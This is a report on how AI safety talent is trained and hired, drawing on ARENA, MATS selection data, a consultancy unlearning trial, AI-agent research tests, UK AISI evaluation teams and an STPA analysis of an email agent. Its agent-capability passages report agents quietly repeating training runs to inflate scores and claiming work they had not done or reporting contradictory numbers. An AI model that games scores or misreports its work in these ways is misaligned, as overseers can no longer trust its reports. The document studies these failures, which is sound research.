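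The best outcome figures come from *Beyond Prompting* (2026), by Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, who taught a seven-week course at a science and engineering university in Japan. The 35 students, mostly postgraduates, met for three and a half hours a week. They studied the basics of ML and then alignment, and did no programming. Each team chose a way an AI system could fail and planned how to test for it and make it less likely. One project later became a workshop paper at ICLR, a major ML conference.

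Only 19 students answered the survey at the end. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aims in ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved them at all. The totals were the same for ML fundamentals and for knowledge of AI applications, so students may have been rating the course as a whole. Because Tan and colleagues didn't ask for ratings at the start, their students' improvement can't be compared with that of ARENA's students.

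### Why ARENA selects for commitment

ARENA chooses participants mainly for their technical ability and how likely they are to work on safety instead of general AI development. It considers the second because the skills it teaches are useful in both fields. ARENA therefore advertises mainly where people interested in safety already look, such as the 80,000 Hours job board.

Participants' plans are weak evidence of the course's influence, because ARENA chose participants partly for seeming likely to pursue safety work. In the summer of 2026, 25 of the 26 had a safety job or intended to look for one. However, their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10.

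An ML engineer who learns safety may also go back to general AI development. The company then loses a safety worker and the cost of the training, but the engineer already had the ML skills and may build somewhat safer products because of the course. When an ARENA graduate takes the same kind of job, the course has helped supply a new developer of more capable AI, so losing a graduate from safety work is probably worse than losing a retrained engineer. But ML engineers may leave more often, because they have a career to return to and a company retraining its own staff can't be as selective about commitment.

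Very little data exists on how often either happens. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three former fellows said they were working or interning on AI capabilities, and one of them described work that included alignment. Fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey, and those who had left AI safety probably had less reason to reply.

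## MATS, a fellowship that measured which backgrounds do well

ARENA's results are mostly self-ratings by the people it admitted. MATS, the fellowship that interviewed hiring managers, also has records of the applicants it rejected and mentors' ratings of the fellows it accepted.

Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Each does a research project with mentors who often come from companies such as Anthropic or from safety nonprofits. A MATS research manager helps when a project stalls. In summer 2026, fellows received $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. About three quarters stay for another 6 to 12 months.

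MATS tells applicants that ML experience is "helpful but not required". Its ideal applicant has done research at about postgraduate level, knows AI safety at the level of an introductory course, and wants a career in the field. People from either route could meet that description.

MATS (2026), an analysis of the records, consists of 31 short reports on five rounds of applications. It is dated 10 May 2026, has no named author and is on a different website from MATS's own. It almost certainly comes from inside the organisation, because it uses private application files and because MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* credits one step to a colleague who, according to MATS's staff page, runs the application process. Another report mentions an instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent, so AI probably did some of the work. In several places the commentary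 contradicts the table beside it, and the tables are safer to rely on.

None of the reports sorts applicants into ML engineers and safety specialists. The closest measures are an applicant's ML engineering score, years of involvement in AI safety, and the kind of place where their referees worked.

### From 2,200 applicants to 120 offers

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. In the first stage they described their background and motivation and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applications. For the empirical track, which is for people who want to run experiments, MATS combined the grades into a total between 0 and 4:

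- total = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- technical execution = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

ML engineering therefore made up 17.5% of the total. MATS also gave less credit for research experience that did not match the projects an applicant wanted to join, multiplying the research score by 0.85 for work in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 for work in a distant one.

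The discount can change which applicant scores higher. Suppose a biologist scores 4 for research, 1.5 for technical execution and 3 for soft skills, while an ML engineer scores 2, 3.8 and 3. With no discount, the biologist scores higher overall, 2.98 to 2.78. If MATS counts the biologist's research as distant, that total drops to 2.18 and the engineer scores higher. A biologist who applied to work on biological risks would presumably keep the full research score.

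MATS planned for about 600 people to reach the third stage, but the data include 791 from the empirical track alone, partly because MATS also let some people in by other routes. In this stage, people applied to streams, each made up of a mentor or a small group of mentors with a shared research agenda. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. Together, the streams ranked 189 people, and MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. Most of the reports count an applicant as chosen if at least one stream ranked them, whether or not MATS made them an offer.

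MATS had set the weights in the formula by judgement. In *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, MATS instead fitted them to the streams' actual choices. Research skill got 57% of the weight, mathematics 23%, software engineering 15%, soft skills 5% and ML engineering nothing. But the calculation covered only 65 chosen applicants, and people who are good at ML engineering tend to be good at software and mathematics too, so the effects of the three are hard to separate. The new weights also predicted the streams' choices only slightly better than the old ones.

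### Whom the mentors chose

Many of the results use a measure called AUC (area under the curve). The AUC of a score is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a score that was always higher for ranked applicants would give 1.

By this measure, experience in AI safety was a weak predictor of an applicant's ranking. The number of years an applicant had been involved had an AUC of 0.597, according to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, and the number of kinds of safety activity they listed, such as courses and research programmes, had an AUC of 0.525. Neither count captures what people did in that time. Someone who read a newsletter for four years would score higher on years of involvement than someone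 who spent one year doing research. Only 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants gave a number of years that MATS could use.

The application form also asked people to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. That score did better, with an AUC of 0.646. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth for agreement with the reference and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth, mainly because applicants with low agreement seldom reached the third stage.

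Agreement with the reference ranking is hard to interpret. Someone might match it because they have thought carefully about AI risks, or because they have read what people at MATS tend to read. A company could easily ask its own ML engineers a similar question before sending them on a safety course. But it might then pick the engineers who already share its view of the risks, and they may be the least likely to notice a risk it has missed.

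Referees predicted ranking better than years of experience did. Streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The figures were 10.2% for applicants with a referee in the AI or ML industry and 8.3% for those without. This fits what employers told MATS about trusting recommendations from people they know. However, applicants who had worked at a safety organisation may have been better prepared.

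### Interpretability, evaluation and oversight

Different mentors wanted applicants with different skills. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* divides most of the empirical streams into three groups. The table converts its results into odds ratios, so a figure of 2 means that an applicant who scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on that skill had twice the odds of being ranked by that group, if the other four scores were equal.

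| Skill | Interpretability | Evaluation of dangerous abilities | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| ML engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Applicants ranked | 41 | 60 | 59 |

Interpretability mentors strongly favoured mathematicians with relevant research experience, while control and oversight mentors leaned towards software engineers with good soft skills. ML engineering helped a little in all three groups, which casts doubt on the zero weight it got when MATS pooled the streams.

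The five scores were worst at predicting the evaluation mentors' choices, with an AUC of 0.667, compared with 0.839 for interpretability. This is possibly because none of the scores measures knowledge of a threat, and the evaluation group includes a stream on biological risks. The low figure for soft skills is harder to explain and may be due to chance, since MATS gives no margins of error for these results.

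### Who did well

Judging by mentors' ratings, getting into MATS seems to have little to do with doing well there. During the fellowship, mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", meaning commitment to the cause. MATS averages the four ratings. There were no ratings yet for summer 2026, so the evidence comes from the three programmes before it.

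All three programmes used the same commercial coding test. Its scores predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.709, 0.703 and 0.783, but they did not predict mentors' ratings. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives rank correlations between scores and ratings of −0.106, −0.184 and +0.022. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put people in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 57 to 71 fellows per programme, each figure could easily be off by about 0.25 in either direction.

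The rest of the application was not much better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes an attempt to predict the ratings from everything MATS had recorded, including education, the coding score and, for the later two programmes, human reviewers' scores. These features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, where 0% is no better than guessing the average for everyone. (The commentary puts all three under 25%, which is wrong for two of them.)

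Even those figures overstate how well the applications predicted results. MATS seems to have used five features for the first of these programmes and nine for the other two. With groups of 57, 67 and 55 fellows, the same number of random features would typically explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation. The applications may therefore have predicted nothing in the first programme.

### What the coding result can't show

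MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and it admitted them partly because they could code. Fellows therefore differ less in coding skill than applicants did, which weakens any correlation between coding skill and ratings (range restriction). Coding skill could still be useful to a safety researcher even if that correlation is weak. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Ten people apply to a programme, and the second row gives the rating each would earn if admitted.

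| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 300 | 340 | 380 | 420 | 460 | 500 | 540 | 560 | 580 | 600 |
| Rating | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Across all ten people, the rank correlation between coding score and rating is 0.92. If the programme admits only the four who scored above 500, their ratings are 8, 7, 7 and 8, and the correlation among them is exactly 0. Those four average 7.5, and the six rejected would have averaged 4.8, but the staff see ratings only for the people they admitted, so they might decide to scrap the test.

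The total score predicted the streams' choices with an AUC of 0.823 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track and 0.678 among the 791 who reached the third stage, according to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*.

However, MATS did not apply a strict cut-off to the coding test. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant, yeedrag (2025), put the average applicant's score at 540 out of 600 and knew of people who got in with 480 or 500. So admission narrowed the range of coding scores less than in the example. But admission also makes coding look less useful among fellows than it was among applicants, because somebody who gets in despite weak coding usually has another strength.

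A rough calculation suggests how large both effects are together. Suppose coding has a correlation of 0.3 with performance among all applicants. Selectors admit the top 10% by overall impression, which has a correlation of 0.5 with coding (this would give the coding test an AUC of about 0.77, near the top of MATS's range) and 0.4 with performance. If all three follow a bell curve, the correlation between coding and performance among the people admitted falls to about 0.16. A study of 70 fellows would detect a correlation that small only about a quarter of the time. If the selectors' impression instead has a correlation of 0.6 with performance, the correlation among those admitted falls to about 0.07, so better selection makes the test look less useful afterwards.

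The ratings fit this explanation fairly well. Better coders tended to get lower marks for mission alignment in all three programmes, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, while the correlations with domain skill were all close to zero. MATS would see this pattern if it admitted some weaker coders because of their commitment. It's also possible that people who do well on coding tests really do care less about AI safety.

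For summer 2026, MATS let 14 people into the third stage because of their coding scores alone. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 people who had narrowly qualified in the normal way. The mentors evidently saw something in these coders that their total scores didn't reflect, though nobody yet knew how they would do as fellows.

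Another check comes from a five-hour research engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants to their joint stream at MATS. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports the results of 87 applicants. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.15 with the coding test and 0.05 with both MATS's total score and its ML engineering score. All three correlations are small enough to be chance, and the 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction applies here too.

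The analysis recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. The evidence supports ignoring small differences between people who code well, but there is very little evidence about people who code badly, because MATS admitted hardly any of them. For winter 2027, MATS still planned a coding assessment of three to five hours for the empirical track.

### What the ratings measure

Even a perfect prediction of these ratings would not show which route is better, because two of the four, safety knowledge and mission alignment, favour people already in the field. An ML engineer with 8 for each technical rating and 5 for each of the others averages 6.5, less than a safety researcher with 7 for everything. A company that planned to teach the engineer about safety anyway might still prefer the engineer.

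The four ratings are also correlated. A single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in them, according to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*. Some fellows may be good in all four areas, but mentors who like a fellow's research probably also give higher marks for commitment, which psychologists call a halo effect.

MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* comes closest to comparing backgrounds, and covers 86 fellows from one programme. The 32 with a referee at an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the rest. The 21 with a referee in the AI or ML industry averaged 7.19, against 7.52 for the rest. At face value, people from safety did slightly better than people from ML. But a third of a point could easily be chance in groups this small, and the safety half of the rating could account for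 all of it. A referee's employer is also only a rough guide to a fellow's background, and a fellow could have one referee of each kind. Once MATS took human reviewers' scores into account, having a safety referee did not further help predict a fellow's rating.

MATS has tried measuring one outcome that doesn't depend on mentors' opinions, whether fellows later published research. In the two latest programmes, the best predictor was the reviewers' score for an applicant's earlier publications, according to MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*. That is useful to an employer filling research roles, but it has little bearing on implementation, which often produces no paper. Fellows also aren't company employees and seldom work on a large production codebase.

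### Where alumni went

Most former fellows who answer surveys have stayed in AI safety. In 2024, 72 alumni of MATS's first four programmes answered a survey, and 49% of them were working or interning on alignment or control, while 29% were doing alignment research independently. The second group matters to a company that expects training to fill its vacancies, because these alumni had not joined an employer's safety team.

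A survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses. About 95% of the 106 people in MATS's table worked at an AI safety organisation, but that share is probably too high because taking part was voluntary, as in 2024. The table also places about four fifths of them at a "frontier lab", which seems far too high, and it does not define the category. When asked how the fellowship had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. So even among satisfied alumni, part of the benefit was that employers could see they had been to MATS.

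MATS's figures for alumni in general are lower. In January 2026 it said about 80% were working directly in AI safety or security, and its website later listed 75% for everyone who took part before 2026.

MATS is well placed to make the comparison that Thomas-Walters proposed, because it has names and scores for the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list. It could compare those who never got a place with the lowest-ranked applicants who did.

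## Machine learning consultancies tested on a safety task

MATS's records cover people who had already decided to work on AI safety. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked at ML engineers in consulting firms. They wanted to know whether funders of safety research could hire these firms, since programmes like MATS train only a few hundred people.

In July and August 2025, eight firms each did the same three-day task, designed for two people working full-time. This is close to a direct test of what ML engineers can do for safety without safety training, but Schons and colleagues don't report how much each team already knew about AI safety. They looked for firms whose ML work was not all in safety, so some teams may have had safety experience.

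### Making a model forget

The task concerned unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove certain knowledge, such as knowledge that would help somebody make a weapon. The firms started with a research codebase that already contained one unlearning method. They had to add a version of it that divides the unwanted data into parts and unlearns them one at a time.

The firms also had to test whether the forgetting had worked, because a model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the information. The test is a kind of attack in which the experimenter retrains the model on some of the facts it has supposedly forgotten, then asks about the others. If the model answers those correctly too, the method had only hidden them. For full marks, a firm had to report the model's accuracy before and after the attack, both on the forgotten facts and on knowledge the model was supposed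 to keep.

Two ML researchers marked each submission. Technical correctness was worth 40%, experimental rigour 25%, and code quality and communication 15% each. Extras such as trying other unlearning methods could add up to 10%. A score above 70% earned a recommendation for technical safety work, and a score of 50% to 70% earned a conditional one.

Three firms scored above 90%, two got conditional recommendations and three got none. A perfect submission with no extras would have scored 95%, so the top three firms either made very few mistakes or made up for them with extras. Two firms worked for free, and the others charged between $45 and $350 an hour. Assuming eight-hour days, the whole task would cost between about $2,200 and $16,800.

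These eight firms were a select group. Schons and colleagues approached 97 firms and reached 47, of which 20 applied. Twelve of those withdrew or did not get through the application process. To reach an interview, a firm needed at least one strong ML researcher or a record of substantial research projects, and a firm that fell short could propose different people. The teams were therefore probably among the best these firms had. Five of the eight passed, which is compatible with a true pass rate of about 25% to 90% among firms selected this way.

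Schons and colleagues had no comparison group of, for example, biologists or aviation safety engineers who had spent a few months learning ML, so the trial can't show that ML engineers would have outperformed such a group. It does show that some engineers hired from outside can carry out a difficult safety experiment in three days.

### Who sets the goal

The marking scheme gave no credit for asking whether the experiment was worth doing. Somebody else had chosen the problem, the method and the codebase, and had decided what would count as success. When the firms started, the codebase already included the retraining attack, which is probably the part that required the most safety thinking, because it starts from how an adversary would try to undo the protection.

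Schons and colleagues found that even the highly competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the results and take charge of the research direction. This suggests that a project like this one needs safety knowledge mainly at the start, to choose the question and the test, and at the end, to judge what the results mean. The people who write the code and run the experiments in between can manage with much less.

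This preference is weaker evidence than the scores. Consultancies have a commercial reason to want the client to define success, because it makes their success easier to show. Some of these firms might have chosen a good direction if they had needed to. Still, their preference fits what employers told MATS about a shortage of senior researchers. Hiring consultants doesn't relieve that shortage and could make it worse, because each new team takes some of a senior researcher's time. The effect depends largely on how many teams one researcher can direct, which the trial didn't measure.

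### How many such engineers there are

Schons and colleagues found 403 organisations that seemed to offer ML consulting, with about 3.27 million employees in total. They estimated that 1,121 of those employees (80% interval 252 to 3,165) could do things like train a model similar to GPT-2 from scratch or turn a written method into working code.

The estimate comes from LinkedIn profiles, which the researchers sorted using keyword searches and, where they could get full profiles, language models. On 585 profiles that people had also judged, the combined method found 79% of the suitable engineers and wrongly accepted about 7% of everyone else. Suitable engineers are so rare in these firms that a 7% error rate would produce about 240,000 false matches, more than 200 for each correct one. To correct for this, the calculation relies heavily on an assumed share of suitable people, which Schons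 and colleagues set at 10% for firms with fewer than 100 employees, falling to 0.1% for those with more than 10,000.

When Schons and colleagues checked their method on AI companies, it estimated that Anthropic had only nine ML researchers among its 2,000 employees, which is obviously far too low. They had assumed 1% for a firm of that size, or 20 people. They had only keyword counts for Anthropic, and they halved all estimates based only on such counts because these had run too high elsewhere. The assumptions alone give a figure of ten, and the data hardly changed it. They attribute the low estimate to the unsuitable assumption and the missing profiles. But they had full profiles for OpenAI and still found only 96 suitable people out of 6,500.

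The assumptions may work better for consultancies, which they were meant for, but some of the 403 organisations are not really consultancies. Yandex, Cohere, Scale AI, Cerebras and Mistral AI account for about 213 of the estimated engineers, or nearly a fifth, and most of those engineers presumably work on their own companies' products. Only about a fifth of the firms that Schons and colleagues approached applied for the work, so the number of engineers a funder could hire is probably well below 1,100.

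### What AI agents can do

A METR employee also ran GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as agents on the unlearning task, eight times each. Every attempt scored between 30% and 40%. Most of the agents wrote a version of the method and documented it reasonably well, but few ran it to completion and none carried out the retraining attack. This was good evidence that a funder could not replace the better consultancies with AI in mid-2025.

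Agents have improved a great deal since then. METR estimates how long a task models can complete about half the time, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to six hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks under human supervision, including some that would take an expert several days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to Infobae's *OpenAI emplea en los trabajos sobre la seguridad de la IA* (2026). The unlearning task was well defined and took a few days, so current agents could probably do much better on it, though no one is known to have repeated the trial.

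Agents have had more trouble with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

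The agents began with ideas much like the original authors' but gave up their most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared.

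Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, team members Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the work.

Agents can struggle even when they have a clear target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a better training method. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, and Fable 5's method did not really help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up.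 GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that already knew of the human method, did better but didn't match that method's gain.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the consultancies' arrangement. The vision holders were scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, who proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers and listed the conditions that a good one would have to meet. Nine AI agents attempted all 15, and none of the 135 submissions met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check most often, on 11 of the 15 problems, although it was also the judge. One failed item was enough to fail a submission, and the problems came from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Even so,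 an agent's supervisor evidently has to do more than set a good goal.

### Where agents beat safety researchers

The best results for agents come from safety problems that people already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. All ten already had public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the agents' results.

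The agents could test and improve their methods for up to 48 hours, whereas the researchers could not revise theirs after handing them in, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. This gave the agents an advantage, but they also did well in a more realistic test. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. On an automated audit, the agent closed 65% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training process.

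This is the strongest evidence against the idea that safety judgement will stay scarce while ML skill becomes plentiful. On these problems, experienced safety researchers had nothing to add once the benchmarks existed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also said people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. But those few decisions may well be the most important ones, and Anthropic has an interest in making this claim because it sells AI agents.

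Somebody still has to decide what to measure and whether to trust the measure. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. They recovered 97% of the performance that the weak teaching would otherwise have lost, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But their best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

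### Which skill becomes scarce

The consultancies sold the skill of turning a specified method into working code, which is becoming easier to get from AI. This fits hiring managers' expectation that demand will move towards people with good judgement about what to research.

But agents lack ML research judgement as well as safety judgement. Recognising that a dataset is too small, or that a better score came from repeating the same run, takes experience of ML research, so even a biologist whose agents write all the code would need some. Agents also still fall short of the standard for ordinary research work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two strongest, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on real tasks from its own work.

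Senior ML researchers will therefore probably stay scarce for longer than engineers who mainly implement. The parts of ML that are most useful to safety specialists may also change. ARENA's participants spend much of their time building networks and algorithms themselves. A threat expert who will have agents to write the code might get more from practice at checking experiments, such as working out whether an improvement is real or just the luckiest of several runs.

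## Safety engineers, biologists and other specialists brought into AI evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models, often before their developers release them. It hires threat experts largely to design and check experiments, and does not require them to be ML researchers. It has described its team for chemical and biological risks as around 20 people, including ML engineers, biologists, chemists and government experts. The institute therefore puts people from both sides in one team, where each learns enough of the other's field to work together, rather than following either route completely.

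### Who does what in an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a risk model, an account of how a particular kind of person could use AI to cause harm. Building a risk model often requires highly sensitive information about threats, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and government experts help refine these models.

The team then writes questions that fit the risk model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes two or three rounds in which people or AI systems try the questions and the team revises them. A common fault is a question that sounds like an exam question rather than something the person in the risk model would ask.

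Getting the best performance out of the model is ML work. Different models respond to different techniques, and testers have to develop those techniques on one set of questions and measure the results on another. A biologist interpreting the scores needs to understand this step, because a low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly.

Experts cannot mark every answer, so a language model does most of the marking, using guidance that experts wrote. When the institute tests a new system, experts typically mark 50 of its answers for each evaluation, and the team checks how well the automated marks agree with the experts' marks. The team also needs human scores to compare with the system's, and collecting them can go wrong for reasons unrelated to biology or ML. When the team paid people for each answer, with a bonus for correct ones, some typed short wrong answers to hard questions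 and moved on.

The AI Security Institute's job advertisements show how much its specialists and engineers need to know about each other's fields. Its *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* posting, from summer 2026, seeks someone to design evaluations and judge whether a model's answers are scientifically meaningful or only sound plausible. Applicants need a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and enough fluency in advanced AI to discuss test design and evidence with engineers. Coding is a bonus. The *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* posting, for the engineer who builds the team's software, lists familiarity with computational biology as a bonus. Both postings give the same usual pay range, £65,000 to £145,000, whereas OpenAI pays its biosafety specialist much less than its agent safety researchers.

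Cyber security specialists need less training to work in ML because most of them already program. The AI Security Institute's job listing *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI* requires strong Python skills and practical security experience, but no ML experience. The researcher builds simulated networks for AI agents to attack, chooses the measures of success and helps interpret the results.

### What the experts changed

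Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, in *Long-Form Tasks*, describe a case where experts disagreed with the automated marker. The institute asked several models for detailed plans to carry out a harmless piece of plant engineering, and a language model scored each plan from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as feasible. It scored 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. Experts then checked a small sample of the plans scored as feasible, drawn from all the models, and lowered more than 70% of the scores.

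Many of these plans left a component generic where the marking scheme required a specific one. The experts had applied the scheme strictly rather than using their own discretion, so a careful reader who knew little biology might have caught some of the same errors. Knowing biology matters more for deciding whether that requirement affects the plan's chance of success. If it doesn't, the team should delete the requirement. An ML engineer could make the automated marker follow the scheme more closely, but would not know whether the scheme was right. Little of this work carries over to the next task, so the institute keeps needing experts.

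The AI Security Institute now reports that models outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work, so AI evaluation needs specialists for more than marking answers. An expert may fail to recognise a good method that the marking scheme left out. One alternative is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with AI and with only the internet, but these studies are slow and expensive. After its first year, the institute was piloting a system that began with quick automated tests and used full expert testing, which could take several weeks, only when the results were worrying. A few specialists can cover many models this way, provided that the automated tests don't miss a dangerous one.

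No known study compares a mixed team like this with a team of ML engineers who have studied some biology.

### A hazard analysis of an agent that sends email

Biologists and security researchers know particular threats, while safety engineers bring methods for finding hazards in systems that nobody has analysed before. Engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry use one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to identify how interactions between parts of a system can cause harm, even when no part has broken.

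*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to an AI agent that resolves conflicts in a work calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

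The analysis begins with losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at the meeting want timely notice of changes, so late notice is also a loss.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. Here, one hazard is that the agent holds private details while writing to somebody who shouldn't see them. Another is that someone has the wrong time for the meeting.

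The analyst then maps who controls what. The user instructs the agent, and the agent gives commands to the calendar and email systems, which send back results. In STPA, the analyst checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows these for the command to send an email. The first two constraints follow Doshi and colleagues, and the other two are further illustrations.

| How the command could be unsafe | Unsafe action | Constraint |
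|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | It moves the meeting and tells nobody | After each change, the agent must email everyone attending |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The email mentions the medical appointment | Emails must leave out private information unless the user approves it |
| Wrong time or order | The agent announces a new time before the calendar accepts the change | The agent must wait for the calendar to confirm |
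| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent emails two of five people and stops | The task stays open until all five have an email |

Finally, the analyst looks for causes. The calendar and email systems both worked properly, but the calendar gave the agent full details of every event, and nothing marked the appointment as private. The user had approved moving the meeting but never saw the email, so the human check covered the wrong decision.

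An ML engineer might respond by training the model to be more discreet or by having a second model check its emails. Doshi and colleagues point out that a second model could also fail to identify an appointment as sensitive. They propose a separate program that intercepts every command. It would block emails containing data labelled private, require a notice after each change, and ask the user only about unclear cases.

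Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a language for describing a system precisely enough for software to search it for violations. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, among sequences of steps up to a fixed length. They had not yet built the program for a working agent, and it would depend on accurate labels, since the email would still go out if the calendar labelled a clinic appointment as public.

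### How much of the method engineers need to learn

Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to analyse a service's reliability. They found defects, and an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, and Mylius does not say what safety training the engineers already had. Still, the pilot suggests that a company could benefit from STPA without a large safety department.

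AI may reduce the work further. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes software in which language models draft lists of unsafe actions and their causes. A human expert found the drafts mostly correct and useful. But noticing a missing hazard is harder than checking the listed ones, and would probably be especially hard for someone new to the method.

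AI tools that draft hazard analyses can also create hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and found, for example, that a tool could email out a report with unresolved errors.

### Safety cases

The results of a hazard analysis can go into a safety case, the argument for releasing a system. The writer starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil used safety cases long before AI developers did.

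For the calendar agent, the main claim might be that it can safely send email within one company. Its developers would have to show that they had found the serious hazards, that their constraints dealt with those hazards, and that the agent could not bypass the program enforcing the constraints. The Alloy search is evidence that the constraints deal with the hazards. Showing that the agent cannot bypass the program would require tests on a working agent.

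Several groups of researchers proposed safety cases for advanced AI in 2024, according to Mylius. A safety case lets evaluators connect a test score to a decision. A low score on a biology evaluation could support the claim that a model can't give much help with a weapon, but only if the questions covered the abilities that matter and the testers elicited the model's best performance. A virologist can judge the first condition and an ML engineer the second. After its first year, the institute itself considered the science too new for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe.

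The claim that developers have found all the serious hazards is the hardest to support. Mylius found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would leave a record of what the analysts considered, though it cannot prove they considered everything.

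### Do AI developers lack safety engineering skills?

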